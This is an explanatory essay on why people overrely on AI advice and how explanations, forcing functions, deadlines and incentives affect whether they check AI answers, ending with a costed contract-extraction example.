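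Misplaced trust is compatible with the strategic account, since the AI's accuracy is a term in the formula, but it weakens the effect of money. With 10 pence at stake, a worker who believes that the AI is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will pay at most 0.1 pence for a check. Doubling the stakes to 20 pence raises this limit only to 0.28 pence, so the worker still won't use an explanation that costs 0.5 pence to check. The stakes would have to exceed about 32 pence before this worker checked it, whereas a worker who knew the AI's true accuracy would check it at 10 pence.

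Anchoring is a different problem, in which people tend to stay too close to a number or an answer they have seen, even when they know they should think for themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved 51% of the way from their own figure to the AI's. The study treats this as moderate anchoring, but someone who considered the two estimates equally reliable and averaged them would move 50% of the way.

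Anchoring could explain why people gave the AI's wrong answers to film questions they might have got right alone. Enke and colleagues found that very high stakes did not remove anchoring, so it could also explain why money helps so little. But it can't explain why people with money at stake asked for advice less often, because they decided whether to ask before they saw an answer.

The remaining explanation is habit, but a fixed habit can't explain how people responded to targeted bonuses. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and the time limit hardly changed how often people consulted it overall. That looks more like personal routines than a fresh decision each time. If habit is the main problem, an interface that makes people pause before accepting might work better than a bonus. But people in the targeted-bonus group accepted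 far fewer answers on images with a bonus than on images without one, and they switched between these two behaviors within a five-minute session.

No single explanation covers all these results, and we would expect a mixture of them to produce a partial response to money. Some people may weigh up the reward while others follow a routine. Someone may also decide to check because of the money, then miss the error because the AI's answer has already shaped how they see the problem. But a partial response doesn't prove there is a mixture, because the rewards were mostly small, and purely strategic people would also respond unevenly if checking took some of them more effort than others.

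To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the pay without giving feedback, offer an easy and reliable way to check, record who used it, and ask people beforehand how accurate they thought the AI was. None of the experiments with AI advice did all of this.

### How unchecked trust preserves itself

Choosing not to check and misplaced trust can also reinforce each other. A worker who wrongly believes that the AI is right 98% of the time doesn't check its answers, and so never finds out that it is wrong 20% of the time. A colleague who starts with a more accurate belief checks, finds errors and keeps checking. The two can behave differently for years, even with the same AI, pay and explanations.

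Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated reliance on AI with 400 artificial agents that each faced 100 tasks. Agents could solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. They learned how good an answer was only if they checked it. If they accepted it unchecked, they got a weaker signal that made the AI look better than it was. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1 when agents learned from checking, and at 0.534 when they didn't. The difference is small and follows from an assumption Biswas built into the simulation, so the result illustrates how trust can stay too high without checking but doesn't show how common this is among people.

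Temporary rewards might help people out of this trap. If a bonus got the worker to check just ten answers, the worker would have an 89% chance of finding at least one error. Someone who had expected one error in fifty might then keep checking after the bonus ended. The 2026 experiments on AI advice didn't follow people after the rewards stopped, so they don't show whether this works.

Biswas also let agents see others accept answers unchecked, which made accepting more attractive to them. As that influence grew stronger, checking fell from 29% of tasks to almost none. With moderate influence, agents checked 4% of the time. Cutting the cost of checking by three quarters raised this to only 12%, whereas letting agents see when others had checked raised it to 100%.

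Biswas concludes that changing what people see their peers do works better than making checks easier. The comparison was uneven, because the simulation gave seeing others check more than three times as much influence as seeing others accept the AI's answer. In a separate analysis of hard tasks with a poor AI, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor. Easier checks may therefore matter a great deal to someone deciding alone, and much less in an office where nobody else seems to check.

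## What changes when accepting is slowed down or time is short?

Accepting an AI's answer is usually the easiest thing to do. To counter this, designers can make answers easier to check or harder to accept straight away. Interface features that make people think before they can accept an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Deadlines discourage this kind of thinking, because people have less time to spare for it.

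### Three ways to make people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on a task about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed how well its suggested replacements scored on carbohydrates and flavour. The forcing functions controlled when people saw all this:

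- **On request:** people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or worked without the AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried two designs.

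| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people who had no AI.

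Forcing functions helped people when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people probably did worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests that forcing functions also made people reject more right answers.

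The paper says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing functions more complex, but did not trust or like them significantly less. The claim is based mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a design did worse when the AI was wrong. That would probably happen with any design, because people who trust an AI more tend to accept more of its mistakes.

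### Effort or fast thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues explain their results by the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, people rarely think through each explanation. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rely on that impression until something interrupts them and gets them to think slowly.

The cost-benefit account explains the same results by the effort each option takes. The worker in the earlier example gets 8 pence on average from accepting the AI's answer and 5 pence from solving the problem alone. If getting the AI's answer involves a delay that the worker would pay more than 3 pence to avoid, solving becomes the better choice. Accuracy then rises from 80% to 90%, but the worker is 3 pence worse off than without the delay. The easily checked explanation in that example improved accuracy more and left the worker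 better off.

The three designs change these costs in different ways. People who have to answer before seeing the AI's answer have already done the work, so accepting the AI's answer saves them no work. People who have to wait can think about the meal without losing extra time. But the wait doesn't favour checking over accepting, because it ends before the explanation appears. If the wait came after the explanation appeared, any check shorter than the wait would take no extra time.

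Two details of the experiment fit the theory of fast and slow thinking better. The three designs did not differ significantly, even though a click takes far less effort than a full answer or a 30-second wait. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, however. The AI's mistakes also look fairly easy to spot. Its list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so someone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the rice, for example, was missing. But most people had little financial reason to look, because they earned a flat $2.50 and only the top performer in each batch got a bonus.

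The two explanations overlap, since Buçinca and colleagues also assume that people avoid slow thinking because it takes effort. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a model in which even anchoring is a rational trade-off, because people need more time to move further from the first answer they see.

Researchers could separate these accounts by imposing the same delay whether people accept the AI's answer or give their own, and hiding the problem during the delay so that nobody can work on it. The delay would then add the same amount of time to both options, so the cost-benefit account predicts no change in how often people accept. If a pause works by interrupting fast thinking, people should accept less often. Researchers could also vary the length of a delay that applies only to accepting. The cost-benefit account predicts that longer delays will have larger effects, whereas a brief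 interruption might be enough to start slow thinking.

What people think about during the interruption also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered changes, but found their questions less helpful. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work overall. Looking for assumptions may have led people to check the plan against what the task required.

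Neither kind of question significantly reduced overreliance compared with no questions. In a further analysis, looking for assumptions probably made people's judgements more accurate than no questions did (*p* = .002, without correction for multiple comparisons). The paper reports the opposite effect, but all the group differences in that analysis run opposite to the raw results, so the researchers probably coded accuracy backwards.

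### Leaving out part of the explanation

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people on the shortest-path task and 210 on the proofreading task. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

The cost-benefit account predicts the order the researchers found, as long as the full explanation is easy to check. Suppose a full explanation costs workers 0.5 pence to check, and they stop checking when the cost exceeds 1 penny. Removing part of the explanation might raise the cost to 0.8 pence for a quick reader, who would still check, and to 1.5 pence for a slow one, who would stop. A group with both kinds of reader would catch fewer errors than with the full explanation, but more than with none.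 If overreliance came mainly from people not thinking enough, partial explanations might have worked best, since they leave people more to think about.

The researchers suggest that partial explanations could be useful in medical diagnosis. They may be right, but for a different reason. A full explanation of an uncertain diagnosis may be persuasive but not easy to check, so leaving part of it out could make it less misleading. Shortest paths and spelling corrections are easy to check, so they don't test this idea.

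People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from explanations in these experiments, and the food task gave a similar result. When participants chose which ingredient to remove, forcing functions reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among people with a high Need for Cognition and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions may therefore widen the gap between the two groups, but they did not report directly testing whether the reductions differed. People with a high Need for Cognition, who seemed to benefit most, also disliked the forcing functions more, while the others rated them about the same as immediate explanations.

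In the food task, people who enjoy thinking accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions when the suggestions appeared immediately. This also casts doubt on the maze researchers' assumption that such people would check anyway. Perhaps enjoying mental effort makes people better at using an explanation once they look at it, but not much more likely to look.

### What a deadline does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules. For example, one rule allowed tranquillisers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and under another rule, this alien's brain fog implied low blood pressure. The AI recommended a medicine and named the implied symptom that led to it, which made the recommendation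 easy to check.

In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw a clock counting down the 20 minutes and another showing a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. Each cell in the table gives the result without clocks and then with them.

| | Overreliance | Seconds per alien | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |
| AI's answer shown immediately | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
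| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |

The clocks significantly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer immediately (*p* = .008). Accepting more overreliance in exchange for speed may still have been sensible. At these speeds, someone without clocks would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 12 points, while someone with clocks would treat 29 and score about 22. In an emergency department, though, a wrong treatment could matter far more than a slow one.

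Some of the overreliance also came from wrong answers that passed the check. About half of the AI's mistakes were medicines that worked but were not the best available. The explanation let people confirm that the medicine worked, but it didn't show that a better one existed.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and found no significant increase in overreliance when the clock was present. People who had worked with the clock stayed fast after it was removed, which looks more like habit than a new decision about whether checking was worth the effort.

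In the cost-benefit account, a deadline can sharply reduce the time people will spend on a check. Suppose a worker values time at 0.05 pence a second, so solving a problem takes 80 seconds and costs 4 pence. The worker will then spend up to 20 seconds, worth 1 penny, on a check. If a deadline doubles the value of a second, solving costs 8 pence, and the limit on a check falls to 2 seconds, worth 0.2 pence. The limit falls by more than half because a worker who finds an error also has to spend time fixing it. If there are only two possible answers, fixing an error takes no time, and the limit only halves, from 40 seconds to 20.

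Deadlines don't always make people rely more on an AI. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not increase reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. Keeping their own answer was the quickest option in that experiment. When people see the AI's answer first, accepting it is usually quickest, so the same deadline can make them rely on it more.

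It also matters which stage the deadline shortens. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair was the same person, saw the decision of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They followed the system more when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. The faces had disappeared by the time the system's decision appeared, so nobody could check it, and relying on it more made sense for people who had barely seen the faces. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but it made only two at each viewing time.

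The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimate first and relied more on the AI under time pressure. A deadline may therefore increase reliance when it makes people's first answers worse, and reduce reliance when it leaves them too little time to reconsider those answers.

### When is friction worth using?

Slowing people down before they accept an AI's answer is most useful when they have no easy way to check it but can catch some of the AI's errors by thinking for themselves. If they can't, it does little good, because they will replace the AI's answers with worse ones. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were more likely to reject wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. More thought does not guarantee better judgement, although the study did not assign people to think for longer, so harder cases may explain some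 of this result.

Errors also have to do enough harm to justify the time. Suppose the 30-second wait in the food task worked as well as the three forcing functions did on average. Over 100 meals, people would spend 50 minutes waiting. They would remove the right ingredient in about five more of the meals the AI got wrong and about four fewer of the meals it got right. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one, or if the delay could be limited to the cases where it helps.

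In an exploratory analysis of people doing the alien task under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half who accepted the most wrong or second-best recommendations. On hard cases, these people scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer immediately. The other half gained no significant accuracy from answering first and mostly lost time. People's tendency to overrely was fairly stable over the 20 minutes, so software could estimate it early in a session and slow down only the people likely to benefit.

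People must also be able to spare the added time. Under time pressure, people who saw a mixture of designs took 66 seconds per alien when they had to answer first and 43 seconds when they didn't. A radiologist with a short list of scans might accept that delay for doubtful scans, but in a crowded emergency department it would take time away from other patients.

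## How should an explanation be designed and tested?

Before choosing an explanation, a designer should find out whether the intended users can recognise a right answer when they see one. A small trial is enough, in which a few of them each get a right and a wrong answer to the same question, with all the evidence the finished product could offer and as much time as they want. If they can't tell which answer is right, no explanation built from that evidence is likely to help them, however clear it is.

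Jessica Hullman also recommends that designers calculate how often an ideal decision-maker would be right if they used everything known about each case, and compare that with giving the same answer every time. Suppose a tool reports whether contracts renew automatically, and 97% of them do. Always answering "yes" is right 97% of the time, so the best possible explanation could add only three percentage points. If an explanation failed to improve accuracy in an experiment, we would learn very little about it.

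Some errors stay hidden even when people have good evidence. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched six people with food-science experience check a chatbot's answers against a database of facts drawn from research papers. The participants could trace a claim back to a sentence in a paper, but they could notice a missing fact only if they already knew it. Similarly, someone using a contract tool can confirm a document's renewal date from the clause it quotes, but can't tell from that clause whether the parties later signed an amendment.

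### Matching the explanation to the task

When an answer follows from a series of steps, people should be able to check each step separately. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that ordinary prose makes this hard because every reader has to work out which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes that scientists publish a diagram of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside each paper, so that the author does this work once for all readers. This is a proposal with a prototype, but the experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives it some support, since students found the faulty step in a maths solution more often when they saw the steps as a graph.

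The best explanation for a factual answer is usually the passage it came from, shown in the same window. In the conservation study, passages saved time without making people miss more errors. Participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment named the source documents as their most useful information whether or not the AI was right. Lee and colleagues showed people the evidence before the answer, because participants in an earlier trial had tended to anchor on the answer.

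When an AI picks the best of several options, people need to see all of them to check its choice. If it names the cheapest of three suppliers and quotes only that supplier's price, people can confirm that price but not that the other two charge more, so the tool should show all three prices side by side. Fok and Weld suggested the same for mazes with several exits but did not test it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar system that rules out unlikely skin conditions and shows the evidence for and against each remaining one.

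Long chains of reasoning may also need a visible mark at the step that seems to fail. These marks are most useful on steps that software can't settle by itself. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a language model's reasoning into sentences, looks up factual claims on the web, and uses logic software to test whether each conclusion follows from the steps before it. It also flags a step if sources conflict or it finds none. This catches more errors but produces more false flags, so the tool shows its evidence and lets people dismiss a flag. The 16 people who tried it said it helped them find errors, but the interviews can't establish how many they would have missed without it.

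### When nobody can check the answer

If people can't recognise a right answer, a recommendation with a rationale will mostly make them agree with the AI. One alternative, which researchers call evaluative AI, is to leave out the recommendation, as the system for skin conditions does, and let the doctor make the diagnosis. This prevents the doctor from accepting the AI's answer without thinking, but it also saves the doctor less work.

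Another alternative is for people to decide without seeing the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which one person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers used more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets to calculate how well this would have worked. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as well in two, and worse in three.

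All three losses came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time. A short calculation shows why. If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

*P*_H·*P*_AI + *P*_H²(1 − *P*_AI) + (1 − *P*_H)*P*_H·*P*_AI.

The first term of the formula covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where they disagree and the second person picks the right answer. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the procedure is right about 90% of the time. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, the formula gives only 70%, compared with 74.6% for people who saw the AI's advice.

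This procedure improves accuracy without reducing the number of AI errors that get through. Compared with ordinary advice, the final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more often when the AI was right, which was 77% of cases. A designer who looked only at overreliance would reject the more accurate method. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Since Berger and colleagues recombined old decisions, we don't know whether people would take as much care if they knew that someone else might make the final decision.

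### Running the test

Once a designer has one or more candidate explanations, the test itself is fairly simple:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and plant errors of the kinds that the AI really makes.
2. Have one group solve the cases without the AI, and time them.
3. Show a second group the AI's answers alone. Give each further group the answers with one of the explanations. Assign people to groups at random.
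4. Pay people for each correct judgement.
5. For every group that sees the AI's answers, record the time per case, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.
6. Use the formula for the gain from checking to combine these figures with the cost of an error.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors when natural ones are too rare to measure how often people catch them, and they insist on counting false alarms too. The designer needs to know exactly where each error is. Lee and colleagues planted errors in an early version of their system by scrambling some of its steps at random, so the number of visible errors varied and the planted errors were mixed with the system's own mistakes. This was adequate for observing how people check, but it would not give a reliable detection rate.

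The tutoring study by Chen and colleagues is a good model for comparison groups because some people worked without the AI and others saw only its label. Palod and colleagues gave people a reason to read the explanations by paying them 25 cents per correct judgement on top of a base of $3.

An explanation may make people more suspicious without making them any better at spotting errors. To tell these apart, Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well people separate right answers from wrong ones:

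*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.04. A detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5% give a *d*′ of 2.68. If people only become more suspicious, both rates rise and *d*′ stays about the same.

In Gan and Gan's example, 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones give a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of right answers to 400 cuts the error to 0.16. The extra right answers help because false alarms are rare, and observing five in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

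The designer should also repeat the test some months later, because people may lose the ability to check the AI's output. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

### Why ratings are not enough

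Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier, but their answers can be misleading. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes to 83% of rationales but only 56.5% of the model's full reasoning. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), people rated error messages rewritten by a language model as clearer than the standard ones, but did not reliably fix more code with them.

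Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The actionable explanations improved performance, but people's ratings did not differ significantly. A placebo group is useful in any test because it shows how much of an effect comes from the explanation's content. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the average error was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 2.87 with no explanations and 3.05 with placebos.

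### Common faults in tests

Guessing can be mistaken for reliance on the AI, especially in tasks with only two options. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. A study has this problem when people without the AI make the same mistakes as the AI nearly as often as people who have seen its answers.

In the tutoring study, people accepted about 71% of the AI's wrong labels, but people without the AI gave the same wrong answers about half the time. Assuming that everyone who would have given the wrong answer alone also accepted it from the AI, the AI misled only about 42% of those who would have been right alone. Experimenters can measure this share directly by asking people for their own answers before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. But answering first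 is a forcing function, so the results may not apply to a product that shows the AI's answer immediately.

Another common fault is including too few AI errors. If the AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything score well, and so does every explanation. The signs are high accuracy in all groups and individual overreliance rates that jump between 0% and 100%. To avoid this, Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong. But too many errors leave too few right answers for measuring false alarms, as in the maths study by Zhou and colleagues. An AI that is often wrong also makes people more cautious, so a designer should follow up with a longer test at the real error rate.

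Many tests also use idealized explanations. In the maze experiments, for example, only wrong answers came with a broken path. False alarms are unusually rare in such tests, so explanations will help less when a real AI writes them. Raees and Papangelis note that an explanation can be wrong when the answer is right, and the other way round. A realistic test includes all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations, in roughly the proportions the AI produces.

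Hullman recommends a randomised comparison with people who see the case and the AI's prediction but no explanation. Without this group, the measured benefit of the explanation includes any accuracy that people gain from the prediction alone. If accuracy rises but people reject no more of the AI's wrong answers, the gain may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

The participants and the task can also be unrepresentative. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments tested laypeople, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that most studies have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong options. Someone editing an AI's draft can keep one sentence and delete the next, so a test that uses drafts should plant errors in separate claims and score each one.

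### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to extract terms, such as payment deadlines, from contracts. The tool gets 10% of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs $20. A worker who reads the full contract gets the term right 95% of the time, at a cost of $2 in labor.

The company tests two explanations. Checking a source passage costs $0.25 and catches 85% of errors, with 5% false alarms. Checking a rationale costs $0.15 and catches 55%, with 3% false alarms. When workers reject an answer, they read the full contract.

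Correcting an error is worth 0.95 × $20 − $2 = $17, and a false alarm costs 0.05 × $20 + $2 = $3. The gain from passages over accepting everything is therefore

0.1 × 0.85 × $17 − 0.9 × 0.05 × $3 − $0.25 = $1.06 per term.

For rationales the gain is $0.70. Reading every contract loses $1.00 per term compared with accepting everything. The totals for 1,000 terms show where the money goes:

| What workers do | Cost of checks | Contracts read in full | Errors left | Total cost |
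|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $0 | 0 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Read everything | $0 | 1,000 | 50 | $3,000 |
| Check rationales | $150 | 82 | 49 | $1,296 |
| Check passages | $250 | 130 | 22 | $940 |

With the rationale, workers check faster and go back to fewer contracts, which saves $196. But it leaves about 28 more errors, which cost $552. A company that measured only speed would choose the worse explanation. The test doesn't have to be very large to detect the difference in cost. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers for each explanation, the difference of $0.36 per term has a standard error of about $0.13.

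If the tool improves and gets only 1% of terms wrong, checking every passage loses $0.25 per term. Using rationales loses about $0.15, so accepting everything is now better than either. Checking passages saves money only when the error rate is above about 2.7%.

The company could still check only the terms most likely to be wrong. Suppose 80% of the remaining errors are in the 10% of terms that come from amended contracts. The error rate among those terms is 8%, and checking their passages gains $0.77 per term. For every 1,000 terms the tool extracts, checking only the 100 from amended contracts gains $77, while checking all 1,000 loses $254.

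Workers need to know where to look for errors. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where it tends to fail were more promising. Software can also flag suspicious cases, but staff who check only those will miss the errors it doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for an American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. A company that relies on flags should therefore keep checking some of the unflagged terms.

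The calculation so far includes the full loss from each error. Suppose the tool is still wrong 10% of the time, but the worker bears only $0.50 of each $20 loss and all of the effort. Correcting an error takes $2 worth of the worker's effort and saves the worker at most $0.50, so checking is never worthwhile for this worker, even if the check itself is free and perfect. The worker would have to bear about $6.50 of each loss before the passages were worth checking.

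Organisations can face the same problem. In a model by Gan and Gan, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from errors invests less in its staff's ability to check. When its automated checker first fails, its staff catch 23% of errors, compared with 50% at an organisation that bears all the harm.

A company can give workers a larger stake in catching the AI's mistakes by planting errors among its answers and rewarding workers who find them. Because the company already knows which planted answers are wrong, it can pay the reward without waiting for a real mistake to come to light. It would also have to deduct something for false alarms, or workers might earn the most by rejecting every answer.
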